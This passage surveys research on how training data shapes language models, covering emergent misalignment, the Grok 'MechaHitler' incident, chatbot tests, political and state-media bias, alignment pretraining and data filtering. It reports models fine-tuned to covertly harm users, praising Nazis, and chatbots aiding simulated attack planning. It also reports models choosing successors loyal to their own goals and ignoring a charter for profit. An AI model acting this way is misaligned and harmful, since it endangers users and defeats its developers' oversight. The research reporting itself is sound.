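Control experiments narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Since the insecure code was identical, the difference must lie in what the answers implied about the assistant, which was helping a teacher in one case and quietly harming a customer in the other. In another experiment, the training examples contained only sequences of numbers, generated by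 a model instructed to be evil, and often included numbers such as 666 and 911. A model fine-tuned on these sequences also gave harmful answers, especially when the questions had the same format as the training examples.

None of the 6,000 coding examples used to fine-tune GPT-4o mentioned Hitler or any political idea. The model must already have been able to praise Nazis, and the fine-tuning made it much more likely to do so. This ability doesn't seem to have come from post-training, because Betley and colleagues found the same effect in a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. That result is less clear than the others, since the base model answered everything in code and the researchers had to rephrase their questions to account for that.

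### Characters learned in pretraining

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to write in the voices of many characters, from nurses to cartoon villains, and post-training teaches it to keep to one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view, training on examples in which the assistant secretly does harm pushes the model towards a different character, with its own opinions on history and politics.

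*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a search for such a character inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers it calculates as it processes text, into patterns called features. Each feature tends to be active on one kind of text. They report that the feature with the strongest influence on misaligned answers was most active, among the pretraining documents, on quotations from morally questionable characters. They named it the "toxic persona".

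In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly bad medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to eight open-ended questions were misaligned. Features connected with sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become stronger, while those connected with refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity had become weaker. The team then directly strengthened single features in models that weren't misaligned. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one feature made 62% of the answers misaligned. Randomly chosen features almost never had such an effect, so tampering with a model doesn't by itself explain the result.

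To find out where the features came from, the team searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful power. The developers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, so the team searched an open corpus instead.

Fine-tuning a model on those human-written documents did not reliably make it misaligned, contrary to the simple version of the theory. Fine-tuning did have that effect when the researchers had a language model turn the same content into questions and answers. Villain stories may thus teach the model a character without making the assistant adopt it, while examples in which the assistant itself speaks that way may lead it to do so. This offers some reassurance about extremist pages in a pretraining corpus, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the documents were mostly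 stories about villains, not political propaganda, and fine-tuning on a small set differs from pretraining.

Other researchers doubt that a villainous character takes over. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on insecure code with ordinary models playing eight toxic characters, one of them a vengeful prison guard. Both groups filled in a standard questionnaire about moral values. The toxic characters put little weight on care and fairness but often a great deal on loyalty, authority or purity. None of them matched the fine-tuned models. The researchers interpret this to mean that fine-tuning breaks down the assistant character without putting a coherent villain in its place. Eight characters are a small selection, though, and the fine-tuned models might have matched one that wasn't tested.

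Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well it would answer them afterwards. That fits the idea that what produces the bad answers is already present in the model before fine-tuning, whichever account of the characters is right. The measurements are also in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes considerably when a different judge scores the same answers, and treats why the effects are so broad as an open question.

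The experiments show that a developer can accidentally bring out extremist views with training data that contains no extremism and that no hate-speech filter would catch. This doesn't mean an ordinary chatbot is close to praising Nazis. Betley and colleagues note follow-up work in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and in which a little further training on harmless examples notably reduced it.

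### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X. It praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and hinted that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

Four days later, xAI explained that a change to the software around the chatbot had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. Grok was instructed to be blunt, not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI said that these instructions led Grok to echo users' posts even when the posts were extremist, and that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

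The timing supports much of this account. The behaviour started and stopped within a day, without a new model, as one would expect if the system prompt caused it. Users' posts were part of the model's input, and McGuffie and Newhouse had shown five years earlier that a few lines of input can strongly affect the views a model expresses. Some users were trying to provoke Grok, so their posts supplied both the subject and the tone.

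But the instructions xAI published did not mention Jews or Hitler. Unless users' posts contained every element, Grok must have learned much of this in training. A model that had never seen people pick out Jewish surnames could hardly have joined in so fluently, and "MechaHitler" is a villain from the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. xAI also trains Grok on public posts from X, so the same kind of text could have influenced the answers through both the model's weights and the conversation.

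Musk partly blamed the training data. Within days of the incident, he wrote on X that he had spent hours trying to correct Grok's political swings through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the foundation model level. He promised that a later model would train on more selectively chosen data. His explanation is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that the model was not at fault, unless the company meant only that nobody had changed the model that week.

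Jokes about "MechaHitler" then led to another episode. When users asked xAI's newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes and sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI changed the system prompt to stop this.

Grok's training made it able to behave this way, and the instructions and users' posts led it to do so that day. How much the particular mix of its training data mattered is unknown. Testing this would require giving the same instructions and posts to several models with different training data and comparing how often each one produced antisemitic posts. If the rates were similar, training Grok on a more selective corpus would probably not have prevented the incident.

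### Tests of deployed chatbots

Two campaigning organisations published large tests of chatbots in early 2026. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which fights antisemitism in the United States, released its *AI Index* in January. Between August and October 2025, its researchers held more than 25,000 chats with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama. They gave each model claims that the ADL classes as anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist or extremist. They asked whether the model agreed, asked for the best arguments on either side, or supplied a document or image and asked for talking points in its favour. Models earned points for recognising and countering the claims. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok scored lowest, with 21.

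A chatbot can score low without promoting hatred. A model that accurately summarised an extremist pamphlet without comment would lose points under this scheme, although some users would want exactly that. People also disagree about when criticism of Zionism becomes antisemitic, and the index follows the ADL's view. But a gap of 59 points is too large for these details to explain. The developers all draw heavily on the public web, so post-training and system prompts probably explain more of the gap than the amount of extremist text each model has learned from. The companies have since replaced most of the models the ADL tested.

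The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online hate and misinformation, worked with CNN to test a more dangerous kind of request for its March 2026 report, *Killer Apps*. Researchers posed as troubled teenagers planning a school shooting, an assassination or a bombing. They tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios, half set in the United States and half in Ireland. Eight of the ten regularly gave help, such as information about targets or weapons.

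Much of that information comes from harmless pages, such as maps and product reviews, so removing extremist text from the training data would not have stopped the chatbots from giving it. They needed to recognise the user's intent from the earlier messages. Claude was the only one of the ten that reliably tried to talk the user out of the attack.

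## Do a model's sources shape the views it expresses?

Training data can change the views a model expresses. Researchers have shown this by training small models on different text and comparing their answers. Only the companies that make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could do the same with those models, so the evidence for commercial chatbots is indirect. Their answers also depend on post-training and on the wording and language of the question.

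Researchers have three ways to look for the influence of a source. They can measure the opinions in a corpus and compare them with the answers given by a model trained on it. If the two agree, the corpus may have shaped the model, but something else may also explain the match. They can also train several models in the same way on different data. A large difference between the models must come from the data, although it might not appear in a bigger model or after other kinds of post-training. Finally, they can try to trace one answer back to particular documents. This is the hardest of the three, and it is usually what people mean when they ask where a chatbot got an idea.

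### Left and right in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues compared three families of open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia) with their training data. They chose these families because their corpora don't overlap. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets and had two language models label every document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. More than 93% of the documents in each dataset were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones.

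The language models that did the labelling may be biased. On news articles that people had already labelled, they identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones in the three pretraining datasets that record web addresses.

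The team then compared data and models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. For each issue, they calculated the stance of a dataset as

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one about free childcare. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across six wordings, 12 sets of instructions and 30 repeats. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model consistently took one side.

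Across the eight issues, the correlation between data and models averaged r = 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern.

| Dataset | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 1.77 | OLMo 3 base | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (end of pretraining) | 1.66 | OLMo 3 base | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 2.27 | Falcon 2 | 0.88 |
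| The Pile (pretraining) | 2.55 | Pythia | 0.66 |
| Example answers (post-training) | 6.28 | OLMo 3 after this stage | 0.96 |
| Preference ratings (post-training) | 4.46 | OLMo 3 after this stage | 0.93 |

The average covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset, but five of them involve versions of OLMo 3, so there is less independent evidence than there would be from seven unrelated models. Each correlation also uses only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so the true correlation could be zero.

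The four pretraining datasets also take similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model that matches its own corpus will tend to match the others too. If RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate at 0.96, and Falcon 2 correlates with RefinedWeb at 0.88, then Falcon 2's correlation with Dolma 3 must be at least 0.71, even though Falcon 2 never trained on Dolma 3. A better test would use corpora that take opposite sides on several issues. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is also a poor guide to a model's stances. The Pile has the highest ratio of the four datasets, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, showed no clear stance on four of the eight issues.

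One result suggests that these stances begin in pretraining. OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model, though its answers were less consistent. Post-training then pushed in the same direction. The example answers used in post-training contained less political text than the web corpora, but that text took a significantly stronger stance on five of the eight issues. Ceron and colleagues call the link between the data and the model's answers associative and say they have not shown that changing the data would shift the answers in proportion.

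### Can a questionnaire measure a model's opinions?

Models often answer differently when a question is rephrased, which makes any survey of their opinions fragile. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) concludes that a single run of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire, does not reliably measure a model's position. The economic score depends on only 18 questions, and the language of the test was among the largest influences on that score.

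Some of the instability is random. *BiAxisBias* (2026) put 40 statements to eight models. The answer changed at least once in 6.25% of cases across three identical prompts, and in 10.5% across three different wordings. More than half of the apparent effect of wording would therefore have appeared without any rewording.

Models also adjust their answers to the person who seems to be asking. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), a political test score reflects the model's usual tendency, this adjustment, and any slant in the questions. A researcher who sends a standard political questionnaire may come across as a particular sort of person, and no way of asking is obviously neutral.

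The answers still mean something despite these problems. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions, then reworded the instructions. Smaller models sometimes switched their vote on a motion, but each model's overall political position stayed much the same. An average over hundreds of questions and wordings is much better evidence of a model's leanings than a single reply, so the 2,160 answers per statement in Ceron and colleagues' study are one of its strengths.

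Base models are harder to survey. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research that found that base models' answers depend too much on a question's phrasing for surveys to work. This weakens the evidence from OLMo 3's base model, though random answers would be unlikely to match those of the later versions so closely.

### Chinese state media

State media offer a clearer test than left- and right-leaning web pages because researchers know who wrote the text and what it was meant to promote. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six studies, five of them about China.

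The researchers first looked for state-coordinated text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus drawn from Common Crawl. They had about 530,000 newspaper articles traceable to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched CulturaX for five-word sequences shared with these articles and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.

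Documents that match state text outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to one. That comparison is a little unfair, because it includes copies of state text on any site but counts Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When the team counted copies of both, the ratio was 12 to one. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the state text.

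Outsiders can't search OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data, so the second study tested whether their models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated text. The team gave each model the first ten words of 1,000 such 20-word phrases and checked whether it produced something close to the other ten. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for phrases common on the Chinese web. Ten words is a short test, and near matches counted, so some of these completions could be guesses. But the team found that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which makes guessing a less likely explanation.

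The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training data. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government;
- other articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates;
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without the state-coordinated ones.

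Every version then received the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's, so a result of 50% would mean no difference. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the figure was almost 80%. The other two sets raised it by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, as did the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

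The other articles covered similar events, so the difference in results suggests that the government's wording had an effect beyond that of the subject matter. The effect was strongest in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and more weakly to other languages, including English. The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in commercial training, because the model was trained on the new articles last, when text tends to have the most influence, and had little other Chinese text to balance them.

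If commercial models have learned from such text, their answers should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English. For the fourth study, the team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers to hide which was which, and asked nine research assistants to pick the one more favourable to China. They picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With another model as the judge, the share was higher for larger models, at 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

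The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and found the same pattern. Neither study isolates state media as the cause. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for other reasons, and the ordinary web pages in the Llama experiment also made the model somewhat more favourable. Some of those pages may reflect state influence too, since censorship removes criticism and people repeat official language without copying five words in a row.

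### Other countries and languages

In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They chose these countries so that text in the language would mostly come from one media system. They asked GPT and Claude models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly less favourable.

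The pattern held when the team used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It did not appear for questions about the United States or China, so the models weren't simply more positive about everything in those languages. But countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, so the study can't separate the effect of their media laws from that of, say, how much independent writing exists in the language. The team accepts that none of the six studies is decisive but argues that state influence explains all the results better than any rival account.

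Most of these tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the studies with newer models on a companion website. The newer models completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases, as expected of larger models. All of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". Its developer's location may matter as much as its sources, because Chinese regulation can also affect post-training.

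State media's share of the web varies widely by language. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), Li, Haider and colleagues extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2. They define state media broadly, including editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, and use an outside database to mark which outlets a government controls. The last column of the table is the product of the other two.

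| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media's own sites supply only 0.2% of the Chinese-language pages, and their share of the English-language pages has stayed between 0.2% and 0.6%. Waight and colleagues found a much higher share in Chinese because they counted copied wording on any site, though they also used a different corpus.

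Within that small English share, controlled outlets grew from 39% of the pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump since 2024 mainly to independent outlets blocking crawlers. Part of the rise also comes from a change in labels. In 2025 the database reclassified the US government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, as controlled, and the team applied that label to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

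State media can also influence a chatbot's answers through retrieval. Li and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked in the languages of the rival claimants and gave the models state media articles to read first. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, the answers moved towards that country's claim. Each model's answers then varied more between languages, especially when the country had published the articles in English for foreign readers. The answers were more consistent across languages when the researchers supplied articles from all the claimants together.

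The state-media articles lowered the models' accuracy in eight of 16 settings and raised it in two. However, the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia, a standard that some of the claimant countries would dispute. The four models are also old now. Still, governments that notice such results have a reason to publish text aimed at chatbots.

### Changing only the data

Waight and colleagues trained an existing model on additional text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models from scratch to test whether stories about badly behaved AI teach AI models to behave badly. They made four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version used ordinary web data, and another used the same data with most mentions of AI removed. The other two used ordinary web data plus synthetic documents, about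 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems chose well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

The team tested the four base models on thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to its own. Across all the questions, the model trained on ordinary data chose the bad option 45% of the time. Removing text about AI lowered the rate to 31%, adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%, and adding stories of good behaviour lowered it to 9%.

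The synthetic documents covered the same scenarios as these questions, so the models might have learned the answers without any broader lesson. To check, the researchers wrote other questions from textbooks, with no matching documents. The good stories still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad stories no longer made any difference.

All four models then went through identical post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on stories of good behaviour chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that the extra examples may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. Adding text that expresses a view therefore doesn't always make the finished chatbot express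 that view more.

This is good evidence that pretraining data can cause a lasting change in a model's choices. The team had the resources to train each version only once, but a fall as large as 45% to 9% is unlikely to be an accident of training. However, the synthetic documents were far more common than most material people worry about. They made up 1% of the tokens, about 20 times the share of extremist and hateful documents in Dolma.

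*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found a much more fragile effect. The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, and gave GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

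The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation. Both knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often, but one usually ignored it when choosing a crew. A questionnaire would not have revealed this difference, which is a reason to be careful about inferring how a model will act from the opinions it states.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Most of Tice and colleagues' post-training covered general skills such as chat, science and following instructions. Its safety examples dealt mainly with dangerous or abusive requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by an AI system, so they probably did little to contradict the stories. Baines and colleagues' fine-tuning did contradict the documents, and even a few examples were enough to override them. Views from pretraining may therefore survive best on subjects that post-training doesn't cover. Commercial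 developers do far more post-training than either team did, some of it based on users' ratings, and its effects can extend beyond the language used in training. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* cites a study in which post-training in English spread a political leaning to four other languages.

### Tracing one answer to its documents

An influence function estimates what would happen to an answer if the developer removed one document and trained the model again. Checking this directly would take a new training run for every document. The influence function works from the finished model instead:

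I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, z′ is the answer, and L is the loss, which is low when the model assigns a text high probability. The gradient, ∇L, measures how much the loss on a text would change if each of the model's weights changed slightly. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the weights change. H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates how the weights would shift if the document were missing, and multiplying by ∇L(z′) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the answer. A high score means the answer would become less probable without the document.

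Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient for the answer was (1, 1). Document A has the gradient (2, 0) and document B has (0, 1). Ignoring H, A would score 2 and B would score 1. Now suppose the training loss curves ten times as sharply along the first weight, so that H⁻¹ multiplies the first number in each document's gradient by 0.1. A's score falls to 0.2, while B's is still 1. Removing A would hardly move the first weight, because moving it far would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

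For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that in larger models, the influential text was related to the answer more abstractly. An odd weakness was that a document's influence fell almost to zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed.

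Influence functions assume that training has brought the loss to a true minimum, which it rarely does in practice. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether the method finds the right documents. They trained small models with and without the sentences that should teach a certain fact or grammatical rule, then checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. For one grammatical rule, up to 86% of the top ten sentences were correct. The method did much worse on facts. When a model had learned from Wikipedia that Paris is the capital of France, one would expect sentences naming both places to matter most. Across many such facts, only 19% of the top ten sentences named both, and 66% named just one.

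Opinions are likely to be harder still to trace. A model's stance on migration may come from many thousands of documents, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the method can miss such group effects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites studies in which influence scores only weakly predicted what happened when researchers removed documents or gave them more weight.

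A simpler approach is to search the training data for the answer's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about four and a half seconds. It is fast because the developers sorted every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, like words in a dictionary.

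OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It then multiplies the relative frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which favors long stretches with rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's tests, it keeps about 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlaps and ranks the documents by how closely their subject matches the conversation.

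This matching works well for a sentence about when the Space Needle was built, because the user can open the matching page and check it. It's less useful for opinions. A model can produce an argument for lower immigration in words that don't appear in any training document, and a stock phrase such as "the rule of law" will match pages by people with very different views. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer. Influence functions and OLMoTrace also both need access to the training data, so only the developers could use them on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

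## Does removing harmful text before training work?

Removing text before training can keep a model from learning much about a specialised subject, such as the biology behind biological weapons. It works less well against hateful attitudes, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text. The filters also delete a lot of harmless writing. In one experiment, a small model trained partly on hateful posts was easier to make polite than one trained on almost none. All the controlled experiments used models much smaller than today's commercial chatbots.

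### How filters work

Developers usually run several filters, starting with the one that needs the least computation. A site list removes every page from certain domains, and a word list removes pages that contain certain words. C4's developers deleted any page with even one listed word, while other developers require two or more, which keeps a news report that quotes one slur.

A classifier is a small model trained on documents labelled harmful or harmless by people or a larger model. It gives each new document a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful documents but also deletes more harmless ones. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports an experiment in which researchers filtered The Pile at several thresholds and trained the same kind of model on each version. The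 last two columns compare each model with one trained on the whole corpus.

| Threshold | Share of the corpus kept | Toxic output | Ability to recognise toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.1% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
| 0.9 | 97.4% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| 0.7 | 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |

Even filtering at a threshold of 0.7, which removed almost a tenth of the corpus, left most of the toxic output. When the researchers gave the model toxic openings to continue, its toxicity score fell only from 88.9 to 83.3.

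Token-level filters target a few words and keep the rest of the document. A classifier scores each token using the text on both sides of it, because "virus" has different meanings in a medical article and a computer manual. The training software can then treat the flagged tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still receives them as context, but the software leaves them out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, the software also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

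Most developers use simpler methods. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical papers and sorted their methods for removing harmful text into eight types. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on rough filters for particular web addresses and swear words, which remove little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions filters for sexual content and personal data and leaves detection of "individual harms" to future versions.

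### Twenty-two harmless documents for each harmful one

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimated that about one document in 2,000 in Dolma is extremist or hateful. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 documents contains 100 harmful ones and 199,900 harmless ones. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 90 harmful documents and 1,999 harmless ones, or about 22 harmless documents for each harmful one. In general:

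harmless documents removed per harmful one = f(1 − p) / (r × p)

Here p is the share of documents that are harmful, r is the share of harmful documents that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags. Because p is so small, the result depends mostly on f. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one in about 2,200 harmless documents, it would remove as many harmless documents as harmful ones.

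Across Dolma's 4.37 billion documents, the original classifier would delete about 44 million harmless documents and leave about 220,000 harmful ones. A developer with trillions of tokens can easily spare 1% of them. The wrongful deletions do more damage if they fall mainly on certain kinds of writing, such as news reports about extremism or pages about particular groups of people. The harmful documents that the classifier misses may not be random either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes how people can plant text in natural-looking formats that are harder to catch.

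### Removing dangerous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model that knew little about biological weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on related biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. A classifier could then decide whether to delete each flagged document. This second check took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main pretraining data, however, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents.

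Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered and unfiltered data and tested them on subjects close to biological weapons, such as techniques for modifying viruses. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. Filtering hardly changed scores on other subjects and on common-sense questions.

The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by post-training could. This matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. But 300 million tokens is not a large amount of training, and O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to collect good enough text.

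The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt. When given the summary of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. A chatbot with web search could find such a paper itself, though a user could also find it with a search engine. Post-training that disrupted how the models handled these subjects stopped them from using information in the prompt, but it failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

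In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. Their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. To label medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, the tool other researchers used to look for a "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to filter the rest of the corpus.

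The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. After token removal, it predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on medical exams, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The token-filtered model did slightly worse in biology but not measurably worse in other sciences or the humanities.

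Filtering tokens worked better than removing whole documents because web pages often mix subjects. A token filter can drop one sentence on food poisoning from an article about farming and keep the rest. It might likewise drop the threats from a news report about extremists and keep the reporting, but Rathi and Radford didn't test hate speech. They found that a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text could make up for poor labels, but would reduce the model's general ability somewhat. Larger models might also learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

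A model can keep much of a harmful skill when its developer removes data late in training. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, cut hacking material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as a post-trained successor to Kimi K3, so Moonshot seems to have cut the material from post-training and kept the same base model. That may be why the effect was modest.

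### Why hateful attitudes are harder to remove

Filtering worked in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment but has given mixed results with toxic text. They suggest that this is because the two kinds of content require different knowledge. A model can't work out the steps of a laboratory procedure from unrelated text, so it doesn't learn them if a developer removes the few documents that describe them. Expressing contempt for a group of people takes only ordinary words and no such precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text. Those models were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones, and a series of bad examples in the prompt could still make them behave harmfully.

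Rathi and Radford also taught their models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many ordinary requests. They attribute this to the model only having to distinguish words it had been trained on from words it hadn't. That wouldn't work for hate speech, because an insult usually consists of words that the model has seen thousands of times in other contexts.

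Post-training can also make filtering redundant. Tice and colleagues studied how stories about badly behaved AI affect models. They found that removing text about AI added little once they had included stories about well-behaved AI. After post-training, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared. They concluded that the benefit did not justify the effort or the risk of deleting useful text. Their result concerns text about AI, so it may not hold for text from racist forums.

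### Adding 4chan on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model that has learned more about toxic language is easier to control. They trained versions of OLMo with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens from C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, to the training data for some versions, so that the posts made up 5% to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so the posts did not replace any ordinary text.

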